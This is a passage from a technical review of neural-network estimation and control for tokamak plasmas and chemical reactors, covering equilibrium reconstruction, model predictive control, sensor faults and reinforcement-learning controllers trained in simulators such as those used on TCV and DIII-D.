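Here x̂ is the estimated state, y is the measurement, and h(x̂) is the reading that the model predicts. The gain K sets how strongly the estimate follows the sensor. The correction also adjusts the estimates of quantities that no sensor measures. If the tank is warmer than the model predicted, it probably held more reactant than the model assumed, so K raises the estimated concentration too. The same idea works for plasmas. *Experimental demonstration of real-time electron temperature profile control in DIII-D* (2025) describes an observer that produced temperature profiles with the same shape as the sensor data but much less noise.

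A network can replace f where the chemistry is too complicated to model. It can also map recent temperatures, pressures and flows directly to composition, using past laboratory results as training targets. Because these results are usually scarcer than temperature readings, it often makes sense to keep the heat balance and train the network to learn only the uncertain terms, such as the reaction rate or the heat transfer L, which falls as deposits build up on the wall.

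None of this protects against a faulty thermometer. Suppose a tank with the nitroglycerine activation energy used earlier runs steadily at 281 kelvin, with coolant at 261 kelvin and most of the heat leaving through the wall. If the thermometer reads 1 kelvin too high, the calculated rate constant is 20 per cent too large and the calculated heat flow is 5 per cent too large, so the estimated concentration is about 13 per cent too low. An error in this direction is dangerous because the tank holds more unreacted material than estimated, and that material could feed a runaway.

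### Reconstructing a plasma from magnetic measurements

In a tokamak, magnetic probes measure the field at single points, and flux loops measure the total magnetic flux through a loop of wire. Each reading combines the effects of currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. Equilibrium reconstruction searches for a plasma that satisfies the Grad–Shafranov equation and fits the readings as closely as possible, by minimising

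χ² = Σ [(m_i − m̂_i)/σ_i]²

where m_i is a reading, m̂_i is the value that the solution predicts for it, and σ_i is the sensor's usual error.

Real-time codes such as rtEFIT on DIII-D and LIUQE on TCV take 1 to 2 milliseconds per solution, according to Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025). DIII-D's standard controller, isoflux, then compares the flux at chosen points on the desired boundary with the flux at the real boundary. The real boundary is a surface of constant flux, so making the two equal brings it onto those points. PID loops turn the differences into commands for 18 shaping coils, 4,000 times a second. Vertical position needs a faster response, so a separate loop runs 20,000 times a second and estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of probe readings, without any reconstruction.

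Magnetic sensors determine the plasma's shape well but provide little information about the profiles inside it. Shousha (2023), in *Machine learning-based real-time kinetic profile reconstruction in DIII-D*, describes the measurements needed for a fuller reconstruction. Thomson scattering measures the density and temperature of electrons from the laser light they scatter. Charge-exchange spectroscopy analyses light from carbon ions to measure their temperature and rotation. Another instrument measures the angle of the magnetic field. CAKE, a program that combines all these measurements automatically, takes minutes or even hours to reconstruct each moment of a shot.

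### Networks in place of the solver

A surrogate model can also replace the reconstruction code. Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 10,000 TCV shots to approximate LIUQE (*Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model for plasma equilibrium*). It takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and ran on TCV's real-time system with accuracy comparable to that of the existing codes, but the team assessed its closed-loop performance only in simulation.

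RTCAKENN does the same for CAKE. It takes the rtEFIT boundary, pressure and field profiles together with the laser, ion and field-angle measurements, and returns seven profiles, including pressure, current density and electron temperature. Shousha trained it on 18,959 moments from 696 DIII-D shots. In each cycle, the software averages the outputs of ten copies of the network. On test data the typical error was about 5 per cent for every profile except rotation. The 2023 version took just under 8 milliseconds, which is fast enough because these profiles usually evolve over 20 milliseconds or more. By 2025 it ran in under 4 milliseconds and had been on by default in over 100 shots, as Shousha, Steiner and colleagues report in *Rapid, Robust, Real-Time AI-Based Plasma Equilibrium Profile Reconstruction and Control on DIII-D*.

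Knowing the shape is only half of the problem, because every coil moves every part of the boundary. For small changes, the shape features P respond to the coil currents I as

δP = S δI, where S = ∂P/∂I

The controller needs the reverse relation, δI = V δP, where V is the pseudoinverse of S. Each column of V is a virtual circuit, a combination of coil currents that moves one feature and leaves the others roughly in place. Calculating V with a physics solver takes at least several seconds, so engineers on MAST Upgrade, a spherical tokamak in Britain, calculate a few versions before the shot and switch between them at preset times. If the plasma departs from the plan, the circuits start to interfere with one another.

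Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, trained eight networks on simulated plasmas from a library of about 918,000. The networks predict seven shape features from 12 coil currents, the plasma current and four numbers describing the plasma's internal profiles. To obtain S, the software slightly changes each shaping current in the networks' input and records how their average prediction changes. The team then requested shifts of 5 millimetres in 5,000 test plasmas and calculated the true response with a physics solver. Features of the plasma's core moved by the requested amount to within 1 to 5 per cent. Errors reached about 15 per cent for the strike point, where the exhaust hits the wall. Circuits calculated with the physics solver were more precise there, but moving the exhaust features separately was difficult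 with both methods.

MAST Upgrade does not yet estimate the four profile numbers in real time, so they have to come from a similar earlier shot. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pentland, Ross and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when these numbers are wrong. In one case the networks used profile numbers for 3.2 megawatts of beam heating, while the simulated plasma had the profiles of a shot that lost a beam and received only 1.8 megawatts. The controller still held the shape. However, in separate simulations a single fixed set of circuits followed the targets almost as well as the networks, and Pentland and colleagues do not claim that the networks improve control.

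The experimental paper in the series, also called *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), reports the team's later tests of the method on the machine. The software first ran during shots without acting, recording the coil currents it would have requested. In the closed-loop experiments, it replaced selected entries of V and left the rest of the controller and the machine protection unchanged. Engineers can therefore still see which coils the controller uses to move each feature.

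### From raw signals to coil commands

Subbotin and colleagues removed reconstruction from the control loop. Their policy for DIII-D, a small network with a middle layer of 256 units, takes raw readings from probes, flux loops and coil-current sensors and returns 18 commands every 0.25 milliseconds. The commands go to choppers, the switching devices that set the coil voltages, so the training simulator had to model the choppers too.

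The simulator, NSFsim, solves the Grad–Shafranov equation and a simple model of how heat and particles spread. During training, the policy received noisy sensor readings, as it would on the machine. A second network, the critic, learned to predict future reward and also received the exact boundary and plasma position. This made training about twice as fast, and the critic is not needed after training. Each attempt lasted at most one simulated second and started from a different plasma, with coil currents shifted by up to 100 amperes. The reward depended mostly on whichever was furthest from its target: the boundary, the plasma's centre or the X-point, where the magnetic surfaces cross. Training took about 500,000 steps and less than a day on a small cluster.

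The first policies were trained on simulated plasmas that had no external heating and cooled during each attempt. On DIII-D, one policy held a plasma for three seconds, and control did not deteriorate when the team switched off the separate fast vertical loop. But this plasma was heated more than the reference shot, and its outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. In general, errors in shape and position grew with plasma pressure.

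For the second group of policies, the team used measured profiles, kept them constant within each attempt and scaled them by a random factor of up to 4. These policies generally kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. Neither changes in beam heating nor injected fuel pellets visibly disturbed the centre or the X-point. Over 11 shots, the typical errors were:

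| Quantity | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma centre | 0.25 cm | 0.5 cm |
| X-point | 0.4 cm | 4 cm |

Subbotin and colleagues attribute the 4-centimetre error to the current near the plasma's edge, which they did not control during training. The figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so they leave out most of the response to disturbances.

In a follow-up, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move the plasma between 120 different shapes. In an independent simulator, the policy's average boundary error was 3.4 to 4.5 centimetres, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 for isoflux, the standard controller, which engineers had tuned for the operating point tested. The policy's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors.

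### When sensors fail or drift

Magnetic sensors can break between shots or during one, and conditions in a power plant will be harsher. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects intense neutron radiation to degrade both sensors and actuators. With the conventional system, someone has to adjust the reconstruction by hand between shots when a new pattern of failures appears.

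Sorokin and colleagues prepared their policy for missing sensors by disabling a random 30 per cent or so of its 114 magnetic channels in each training attempt and substituting their average values. On DIII-D, 33 of these channels were out of service. In simulations with the same 33 missing, the boundary error averaged 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained only for that set of failures. Training with 10 per cent of channels missing left the policy fragile, with an error of 5.4 centimetres, while training with 50 per cent missing made it lose the X-point configuration for some shapes. In experiments on DIII-D, the errors were 2.6 to 3.4 centimetres. The team fixed the list of missing sensors before each shot, so these results do not cover a sensor that fails during one.

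An offset is harder to handle than a dead channel because the reading still looks normal. In one of the DIII-D shots, the X-point was 6.9 centimetres from its target on average, although two simulators had predicted errors of 1.0 and 2.8 centimetres. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset. The calibration of EFIT, the reconstruction code, would compensate for such an offset, but the policy receives the uncorrected readings.

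A different fault occurred on RTCAKENN's first shot, when a software bug gave all the laser measurements the same position in the plasma and turned the input profiles into flat lines. The output profiles still looked physically reasonable, because the laser or ion data had sometimes been replaced with zeros or random values during training, and the network had learned to fill the gap from the other instruments. When Shousha checked two moments with data missing, the average discrepancy was about 15 per cent for electron density and 13 per cent for electron temperature. The network fills gaps using relationships that held in past shots, so larger errors are likely in an unusual plasma. If an instrument stops sending data, the software keeps using its last valid reading, which becomes less accurate as the shot continues.

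Actuators can fail too. In *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) built a controller called ECHO for gyrotrons, the microwave sources that heat the plasma. A network trained on ray-tracing calculations predicts where each beam would deposit its heat at each mirror angle. In every cycle, the controller searches for the angles and powers that bring the heating closest to a target profile. When a gyrotron fails, the controller leaves it out of the search and uses the others to compensate as far as they can. This takes time because the mirrors turn only about 5 degrees in 100 milliseconds. ECHO kept working through real gyrotron failures on DIII-D. But it takes its density and temperature profiles from RTCAKENN, so a fault in the laser data could misdirect the beams even when every gyrotron is working.

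Slow drift needs a different remedy, retraining, because a network trained once becomes less accurate as the machine changes. In *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025) studied the coils that produce DIII-D's toroidal field, the main field around the ring. Magnetic forces bend these coils, sometimes far enough to cause brief electrical shorts. A network predicts the bending from nine signals, including coil and plasma currents. Without updates, its average error on later shots was 22 per cent. Retraining it after every shot on the last five shots reduced that to 4 per cent, and the absolute error fell from 0.119 to 0.024.

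The network without updates had also become overconfident, because its predicted uncertainty rose too little as the data drifted. Retraining largely corrected this. Rajput and colleagues then combined five networks, retrained on between 1 and 200 of the most recent shots, and weighted each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its predicted uncertainty. This cut the error by a further 10 per cent.

These results are for the mechanical deflection of coils, not the state of the plasma. They come from archived shots, and real-time use was still only planned. The method also needs the true deflection after each shot, which displacement sensors on the coils provide. Some of these sensors occasionally stuck near zero, and the team removed the affected shots. Slow sensor drift would be harder to spot, and retraining would train the network to reproduce it.

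### What an operator can inspect

With a conventional controller, an operator can use the reconstructed boundary to judge whether the plasma is out of place or the controller is responding badly. The fit also helps reveal faulty sensors. It has far fewer free parameters than measurements, so a faulty sensor's reading tends to be inconsistent with the rest and raise χ². A policy that maps raw signals to commands provides neither check, so if it issues a strange command, engineers cannot easily tell whether a probe has failed or the plasma is unlike anything in training.

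Sorokin and colleagues partly restored this view by adding an output that estimates the distance between the boundary and its target. On two DIII-D shots, the estimated points lay on average 1.2 and 1.4 centimetres from the EFIT boundary. This test is lenient because it measures the distance to the nearest part of the boundary, so a point that has slid along the boundary still scores well. The shot with the 1.4-centimetre average is the same one that had the 6.9-centimetre X-point error. The coil commands come from a separate output, so they can be wrong even when the shape estimate is correct.

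A simpler remedy is to keep rtEFIT running beside the policy, both as a display for operators and as a basis for limits on the gap between plasma and wall. It can run more slowly than the policy, but missing sensors will still degrade its estimates. An explicit estimate can also mislead operators, as happened when the laser data were wrong and RTCAKENN still produced reasonable-looking profiles. Operators therefore need some sign of how far to trust the estimate. RTCAKENN already runs ten networks in every cycle, so displaying their disagreement would take very little extra computation.

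## Choosing control inputs by optimising over a learned model

A controller can compare possible inputs before applying any of them if it has an estimate of the plant's current state and a network that predicts how the plant will respond. Model predictive control (MPC) does this in every control cycle. Because an optimisation program chooses the input using the network's predictions, engineers can still read the controller's objectives and constraints directly from the problem it solves.

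### The optimisation problem

In each cycle, the controller looks for the inputs u₀, …, u_{H−1} that minimise

J = Σ (x̂_k − r_k)ᵀ Q (x̂_k − r_k) + Σ Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k

subject to

x̂_{k+1} = f_θ(x̂_k, u_k), u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max, x_min ≤ x̂_k ≤ x_max

The forecast starts from the estimated current state, x̂₀, and runs for H steps, called the horizon. The target at step k is r_k, and Δu_k is the change in input since the previous step. As in a linear quadratic regulator, Q sets the penalty on error, but R here penalises abrupt changes in the inputs.

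The controller can always respect the input limits because it issues the commands itself, but it can impose the state limits only on its forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the plant can cross a limit while every predicted state stays inside it. A disturbance can also push the plant so far that no allowed input brings it back within the limits at the next step, which leaves the optimisation problem with no solution. Engineers usually avoid this by letting predicted states exceed their limits and penalising the excess. They replace x̂_k ≤ x_max with x̂_k ≤ x_max + s_k, where s_k cannot be negative, and add a large multiple of s_k² to J.

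A controller with a short horizon can miss delayed effects. In a reactor where extra cooling lets unreacted feed accumulate, a one-minute horizon might cover the initial drop in temperature but not the later rise. A longer horizon captures such effects, but it adds unknowns to the search and relies on less accurate forecasts. In tests on DIII-D data, the recurrent model by Sonker and colleagues explained on average 94 per cent of the variation in 27 plasma quantities one step (20 milliseconds) ahead, 80 per cent at five steps and 63 per cent at 20.

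The controller applies only u₀, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again, which corrects part of the forecast error. A constant error would still leave the plant slightly off target, so controllers commonly add the latest forecast error to all the forecasts in the next cycle.

### A profile controller on DIII-D

Tokamak researchers used linear models for profile control long before they used neural networks. *A general infrastructure for data-driven control design and implementation in tokamaks* (Abbate, Conlin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers perturbed a plasma around a reference condition, recorded how its profiles responded to three actuators, and used the resulting matrix for feedback. This method assumed that the response did not change with time and that each actuator always deposited its power in the same place, so the matrix was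 reliable only near the reference condition.

A newer controller on DIII-D uses a neural network to extend the linear approach to a wider range of plasmas (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*). Each cycle begins with the plasma current, the toroidal field, the operators' target profiles and the profiles reconstructed by RTCAKENN. In 4 milliseconds, an encoder compresses the reconstructed profiles into a list z of about ten numbers and the target profiles into a second list, z*. A solver then spends up to 10 milliseconds finding the inputs that bring z closest to z*. These inputs are the power and torque of the neutral beams (fast atoms that heat the plasma and make it rotate), the microwave power, and the voltage on a deuterium gas valve. Lower-level programs turn them into instructions for individual beams and microwave sources, and the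 cycle repeats after 20 milliseconds.

The solver is fast because the model is linear in z. Starting from z₀, the first two predictions are

z₁ = A z₀ + B u₀

z₂ = A² z₀ + A B u₀ + B u₁

and later ones follow the same pattern. Each predicted state is a fixed term plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If U is the list of all inputs over the horizon, the cost becomes

J = ½ Uᵀ P U + qᵀ U + constant

This is a quadratic program. With suitable weights, J is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and the actuator limits are linear constraints. The solver therefore cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum, and engineers can predict fairly well how long it will take. If a general neural network replaces A and B, the solver can get stuck, and its running time is harder to predict.

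The encoding also has disadvantages. The solver works with differences between z and z*, and a small difference may correspond to a large temperature error somewhere in the plasma. Limits on the plasma are also harder to include because the encoder is nonlinear. A cap on the central temperature is simple to write in physical units, but it becomes a curved boundary in z, which doesn't fit a quadratic program. The DIII-D solver receives limits on the actuator hardware but none on the plasma.

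Before the experiments, the group tested an earlier version of the controller in simulation (Farre Kaga, Abbate and colleagues, *Machine learning control of DIII-D profiles using a linear profile predictor*). They used a separately developed predictor as the simulated plasma, which was a fairer test than letting the controller act on its own model. This earlier controller could also adjust the plasma current and the toroidal field. Shousha and colleagues then scheduled a DIII-D experiment for 23 April 2025, in which operators would withhold some measurements.

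Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that the controller has since run on DIII-D and accurately controlled the rotation and density profiles at all 33 points. The experiments show that a tokamak can run this kind of optimisation in real time. However, the researchers do not give tracking errors, so it is unclear how closely the plasma followed its targets, and they do not compare the controller with a simpler one, such as a PID loop.

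### Using a nonlinear model within the cycle time

A single pair of matrices may not describe a plant over its whole range, even after encoding. The controller can instead keep the nonlinear network and linearise it in each cycle, by computing how the network's output changes with small changes in x and u around the current state. The linear model then has to be accurate only over one horizon, and the optimisation is again a quadratic program.

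Panagiotis Christofides's group at UCLA took this approach with a laboratory electrochemical reactor, which uses electricity to convert carbon dioxide into products such as ethylene. The reactions at the electrode are hard to describe from first principles, so the group trained a recurrent network on experimental data to make the forecasts for MPC. In reactor control, the solver usually has enough time to finish, so the quality of the state estimate may matter more than the solver's speed.

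Another approach avoids linear models altogether and searches by trial. In the cross-entropy method, the software draws K random input sequences, runs each one through the network, and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws new sequences near the best ones and repeats the test. Sonker and colleagues compared this form of MPC with learned policies for DIII-D profile control. All the tests were in simulation, with the average of 25 networks standing in for the plasma, and each planning cycle used just one of the networks. The MPC versions used two rounds of sampling. Scores closer to zero are better:

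| Controller | Time per cycle | Rotation score | Electron temperature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with memory of the shot | 0.29 ms | −298.5 | −148.6 |
| MPC, 32 sequences, 5 steps | 42.0 ms | −304.0 | −159.7 |
| MPC, 64 sequences, 3 steps | 28.3 ms | −366.0 | −168.4 |
| MPC, 16 sequences, 2 steps | 14.9 ms | −358.4 | −203.8 |
| Policy without memory | 0.08 ms | −383.2 | −183.8 |

The control interval on DIII-D was 20 milliseconds. Collecting the measurements and reconstructing the profiles took 8 to 11 milliseconds, which left 9 to 12 for choosing the control inputs. The best MPC version needed about four times that long, and even the fastest did not finish in time. Sonker and colleagues conclude that MPC works well only at settings too slow to deploy.

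Their result concerns computing time more than control quality. The best MPC version scored slightly worse than the best policy on both tasks, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors. A longer horizon helped much more than more sequences did, but it also took more time, because the software can test many sequences in parallel but must calculate the steps of each sequence one after another. With a two-step horizon, going from 16 to 96 sequences raised the time only from 14.9 to 22.4 milliseconds.

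The conclusion also applies only to this planner, which ran on four processor threads. Random sampling is an inefficient way to choose 20 numbers (four actuators over five steps), and it does not use the neural network's gradients. A smaller network or a graphics processor might change the outcome. The latent-linear controller on DIII-D needs about 14 milliseconds to encode and solve, which would also exceed the 9 to 12 milliseconds left in this study. It fits within its own 20-millisecond cycle because Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues treat the profiles as an input that other software has already prepared.

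A policy is faster because its search takes place during training, which took 22 hours on a graphics processor for the best policy in the table. But it is less flexible than MPC. If a heating beam fails, an engineer can set that beam's upper limit to zero in the MPC problem, and the next solution will account for this. A policy can compensate only if its training prepared it for such a failure.

### Designing a feedback law from a learned time-stepper

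Engineers can also use the learned model before operation to derive a simple feedback law. Fabiani and colleagues do this with a neural operator S that advances a whole field u, such as a temperature profile, by one short time step.

The first task is to find the steady state that the controller should maintain. Running S forward will not find it if the state is unstable, because the simulation drifts away. The software instead looks for a field that S leaves unchanged:

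u* = S(u*)

It solves this equation with Newton's method, which works for stable and unstable states alike. Newton's method requires the effect of small changes in u, and the software obtains this by running the operator with and without a small disturbance v:

J v ≈ [S(u* + εv) − S(u*)] / ε

Here J is the matrix that multiplies a small disturbance in each step, and ε is a small number. The software never has to compute the whole matrix, which would be very large for a finely resolved field.

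The same calculation shows which disturbances are dangerous. If J v = μ v, the pattern v keeps its shape and is multiplied by μ at every step, so it grows if μ is greater than 1 in size. The Arnoldi method extracts the few patterns with the largest μ from a short series of these products. The remaining patterns die away quickly without help. Engineers can therefore describe the plant near u* by the amplitudes y of a few patterns:

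y_{n+1} = F y_n + D z_n

where z holds the actuator settings. The matrix F comes from the Arnoldi calculation, and the software finds D by perturbing each actuator. The feedback law is then z_n = −K y_n. The gain K can come from the Riccati equation, as in a linear quadratic regulator, or from pole placement, in which the engineer specifies how fast each pattern should shrink.

Fabiani and colleagues tested the method on the Liouville–Bratu equation,

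∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + 2 exp(u) + actuation

on a line of length 1 with u held at zero at both ends. The exact solution gives two steady states, one peaking at about 0.33 and the other at about 2.9. The lower one is stable. At the upper one, linearizing the equation gives a growth rate of about 16 per unit time, so a disturbance grows by 1.6 per cent in each step of 0.001. This is the state that the controller had to hold, using three local actuators. Under pole placement, the five slowest patterns were to shrink to between 30 and 80 per cent of their size at every step.

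The simulation started with u almost twice its target value at the midpoint, and both types of controller brought it back to the target. The final error was about one ten-millionth with the neural operator and close to the computer's rounding error with a conventional solver.

These figures do not measure how well the learned controller would work on a real plant. Fabiani and colleagues tested it on the neural operator used to design it, not on the conventional solver. They also trained the operator without any actuation and assumed that the actuators' effect simply adds to the field after each step. They leave the effect of a mismatch between model and plant to future work. The control law needs only a few multiplications per cycle, so it would be fast enough for almost any plant. But it needs an estimate of the whole field and does not account for actuator limits.

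### Planning a whole rampdown in advance

On TCV, Wang and colleagues used their learned model to plan the rampdown before the shot began. They had reason to expect this to help, because fairly small changes to the rampdown in an earlier experiment had greatly lowered the plasma current at the moment the plasma ended, though only in low-performance plasmas. A lower final current is safer because less magnetic energy remains if the plasma disrupts.

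A plan that works for one version of the model may fail if a parameter is slightly wrong. The team therefore looked for a schedule that works across many versions. In outline, the search maximises

(1/M) Σ R(u; θ_i)

where u is the complete schedule of inputs, θ_i is one possible set of uncertain parameters, and R is a reward for ending the plasma while staying away from instability limits. Each candidate requires many simulated rampdowns, which the model's speed makes practical. The team used reinforcement learning for the search, but the result was a fixed schedule. No network chose inputs during the shot. In high-performance plasmas, the new schedules led to statistically significant improvements over earlier rampdowns.

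Planning in advance leaves time for a wide search, and operators can inspect the schedule before using it, but the schedule cannot adapt during the shot. When a heating beam failed in one of the two high-current shots, the rest of the schedule was still designed for a working beam, whereas MPC would have replanned from the next measurement. A schedule also accounts only for the uncertainties its designers included, and at first they left out the gap between plasma and wall.

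### When the model is too optimistic

MPC's repeated measurements correct many model errors, but only while the actuators have enough strength left to make the correction. Consider a reactor whose temperature is x units above its target and tends to run away:

x_{t+1} = 1.2 x_t + u_t, with u_t between −1 and 1

Without control, the deviation grows by 20 per cent per cycle. Full cooling, u = −1, removes one unit. The deviation therefore shrinks only if 0.2x is less than 1, so the plant is recoverable only for x below 5. Suppose the learned model has a growth factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2, an error of about 8 per cent. In the model, the plant is recoverable up to x = 10.

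Near the target, this error hardly matters. At x = 0.5, the controller chooses u = −0.55, which would bring x to exactly zero in the model. In the real plant, x goes to 0.05, and in the next cycle to 0.005. Full cooling brings the plant back from any starting point below 5, although slowly if it starts just under 5. An engineer who tested the controller only in that range would find no fault.

At x = 7, the same controller applies full cooling and predicts a recovery, but the plant gets hotter:

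| Cycle | Present x | Predicted next x | Actual next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.70 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 7.67 | 8.46 |
| 4 | 8.46 | 8.30 | 9.15 |
| 5 | 9.15 | 9.06 | 9.98 |
| 6 | 9.98 | 9.97 | 10.97 |

For six cycles in a row, the model predicts that the temperature will fall. Fresh measurements do not help because the controller is already cooling as hard as it can. A better model would have helped only if it had kept the plant from passing 5.

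Either a disturbance or the optimiser itself could carry the plant that far. Suppose the reactor yields more product at higher temperatures, and the engineer includes yield in the objective and sets a state limit of 8, which the model predicts is comfortably below the limit of 10. The objective then rewards moving the plant towards 8, but once the plant passes 5, no allowed command can bring it back.

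Comparing forecasts with measurements can expose the error in time. At x = 3 with full cooling, the model predicts 2.3 but the plant goes to 2.6, so the true growth factor is (2.6 + 1)/3 = 1.2. The error is much harder to detect close to the target. At x = 0.05 the forecast is wrong by only 0.005, which sensor noise could easily hide. A controller that keeps the plant very steady near the target therefore produces little information about whether its model is right. Engineers can get more by deliberately moving the plant a short way from the target while keeping it well inside the recoverable region.

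They can also set the state limit for the worst plausible case. If the growth factor could be as high as a_max and disturbances add up to w per cycle, the plant is certain to be recoverable only for

|x| < (1 − w)/(a_max − 1)

With a_max = 1.25 and w = 0.2, the limit is 3.2. This limit excludes part of the range in which the real plant would recover, and it protects the plant only if the true growth factor is no higher than a_max. An ensemble of networks can be used to estimate a_max, though all of the networks may underestimate the true growth factor.

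For vertical control of a plasma, the recoverable distance is roughly proportional to the available coil voltage divided by the growth rate. If the growth rate doubles during a shot, the distance halves. The controller's state limit therefore has to change with the growth rate, so the controller needs a real-time estimate of that rate.

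## Training a controller in a physics simulator and running it on the machine

A physics simulator lets a reinforcement learning (RL) policy train without risk to the machine. Policies trained this way have controlled plasmas on TCV, DIII-D, EXL-50U and EAST. All of them had to work despite differences between the simulator and the machine, called the sim-to-real gap.

### The TCV experiment

Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and EPFL, the Swiss university that operates TCV, published the first magnetic controller of this kind in 2022. A conventional design starts from precomputed coil currents and adds separate PID loops for vertical position, radial position and plasma current, often with another loop for shape. Engineers must rework much of it whenever the target plasma changes. The 2022 controller replaced these loops with a single network, trained from scratch for each type of plasma.

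The simulator, FGE, is a free-boundary code, so it calculates where the plasma's edge lies instead of taking the edge as given. At each step it updates the currents in the coils and the vessel, using the applied voltages and the voltages that changing currents induce. It then solves the Grad–Shafranov equation for the plasma and uses a simple circuit equation to calculate the total plasma current. Two adjustable numbers describe the inside of the plasma, one for its pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre.

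Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ r_t

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The team used γ = 0.99. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, a reward 10 milliseconds away therefore counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of an immediate one.

As in the later work on DIII-D, the policy, or actor, learned alongside a critic, and the training algorithm shifted the actor towards commands that the critic scored highly. The actor had to run within 50 microseconds on TCV, so the team limited it to about 266,000 parameters and gave it no memory. The critic runs only during training, so it could be larger. It had about 718,000 parameters and a recurrent layer, which let it infer from past measurements what a single set of readings does not show, such as the effect of delays. A critic without memory did worse, even with 3.4 million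 parameters.

For each policy, 5,000 copies of the simulator usually ran in parallel for one to three days. Most attempts covered one second of plasma. They started from a state reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot, at the moment the policy would take over on the machine.

In the experiments on TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset time. The policy then took over with no further tuning and sent voltage commands to all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. During training it had randomly varied its voltages to explore, but on TCV it used only the average command, so the same readings always produced the same voltages.

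The first test followed the stages of a full shot. The policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 centimetres, created an X-point and returned the plasma to its starting shape for shutdown. Later tests used more difficult shapes. The root-mean-square errors were:

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
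| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D shape reversed) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The team had aimed to keep errors within 5 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 2 centimetres for the shape in the basic sequence. The shape errors come from a reconstruction code that agrees with camera images only to about 1 centimetre, so differences of a few millimetres mean little. Degrave and colleagues give no error figures for a conventional controller on the same targets. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the learned controller is flexible than that it is more accurate.

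The "droplet" experiment is the clearest example of that flexibility. The policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel, one above the other, for the whole 200-millisecond test while raising the current in each. To prepare it, the team changed the simulated starting state and wrote a reward for holding both plasmas in position as their currents rose. They also had to simplify the physics by assuming the droplets had no pressure. They think conventional methods could probably do the same, but only after much work on new coil programmes, estimators and gains.

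### Turning several goals into one reward

A policy for plasma shape has to satisfy several goals at once, and RL needs a single number. The TCV team first converted each error e into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by DeepMind and EPFL, write the score in a form equivalent to

q(e) = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − g)/(b − g))), capped at 1

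The designer chooses a good error g, at which the score reaches 1, and a bad error b, at which it is 0.1. A second formula combines the scores:

r = Σ w_i q_i exp(α q_i) / Σ w_i exp(α q_i)

The weights w_i set the importance of each goal. A negative α gives the worst score the most influence, so the policy cannot earn a high reward while neglecting one goal. Sorokin and colleagues used α = −5 on DIII-D to combine boundary and X-point scores. If the boundary scores 0.9 and the X-point 0.3, the reward is 0.33, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. Raising the X-point score to 0.4 increases the reward to 0.44. But raising the boundary score from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the reward slightly, to 0.32, because the formula gives less weight to a higher score. A reward that looks reasonable can therefore favour something its designer did not intend.

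A loosely specified reward can also produce a useful solution that the designers didn't expect. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only a steady position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. That was a sensible solution to the task as specified, but useless to a physicist who wanted a stretched plasma.

The choice of g and b affects accuracy. The 2022 reward used 0.5 and 5 centimetres for shape, so reducing an error below 0.5 centimetres did not increase the reward. On the simple task of holding a fixed shape, policies trained with this reward had an average error of 0.57 centimetres in simulation. Tracey and colleagues changed the values to 0 and 2.5 centimetres, and the error fell to 0.20 centimetres.

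Strict rewards can prevent policies from learning harder tasks. When the team used the strict reward for the X-points of a snowflake plasma from the beginning, most policies failed to bring the second X-point into place. Their early attempts were so far off that they scored close to zero, and small improvements barely raised the score. Training first with the loose reward and then with the strict one worked much better, reducing the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 centimetres. The same amount of extra training with the loose reward reduced it only to 0.54.

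The 2022 policies also left a lasting offset in the plasma current, because a network without memory cannot add up past errors as a PID controller does. Tracey and colleagues gave the policy an extra input, the average current error since the start of control. In simulation this greatly reduced the offset, though the shape error rose slightly. They preferred this to a recurrent policy, which might learn details of the simulator that don't match the machine.

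Their last change shortened training. FGE needs about two seconds of computing for each 0.1-millisecond step, so one second of plasma takes more than five hours. If a policy has to create an X-point halfway through a shot, each attempt requires simulating the first half too. The team split the shot into three parts and started some copies of the simulator at the beginning of each part, while others still ran the whole shot. This cut the training time for one demanding task from about 40 hours to 10.

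### Measures against the sim-to-real gap

A policy can exploit any detail of its simulator, including inaccurate ones. For example, if sensor readings arrive instantly in the simulator, strong corrections may work well there but cause oscillations on the machine, where each correction arrives late. Degrave and colleagues took three kinds of precaution.

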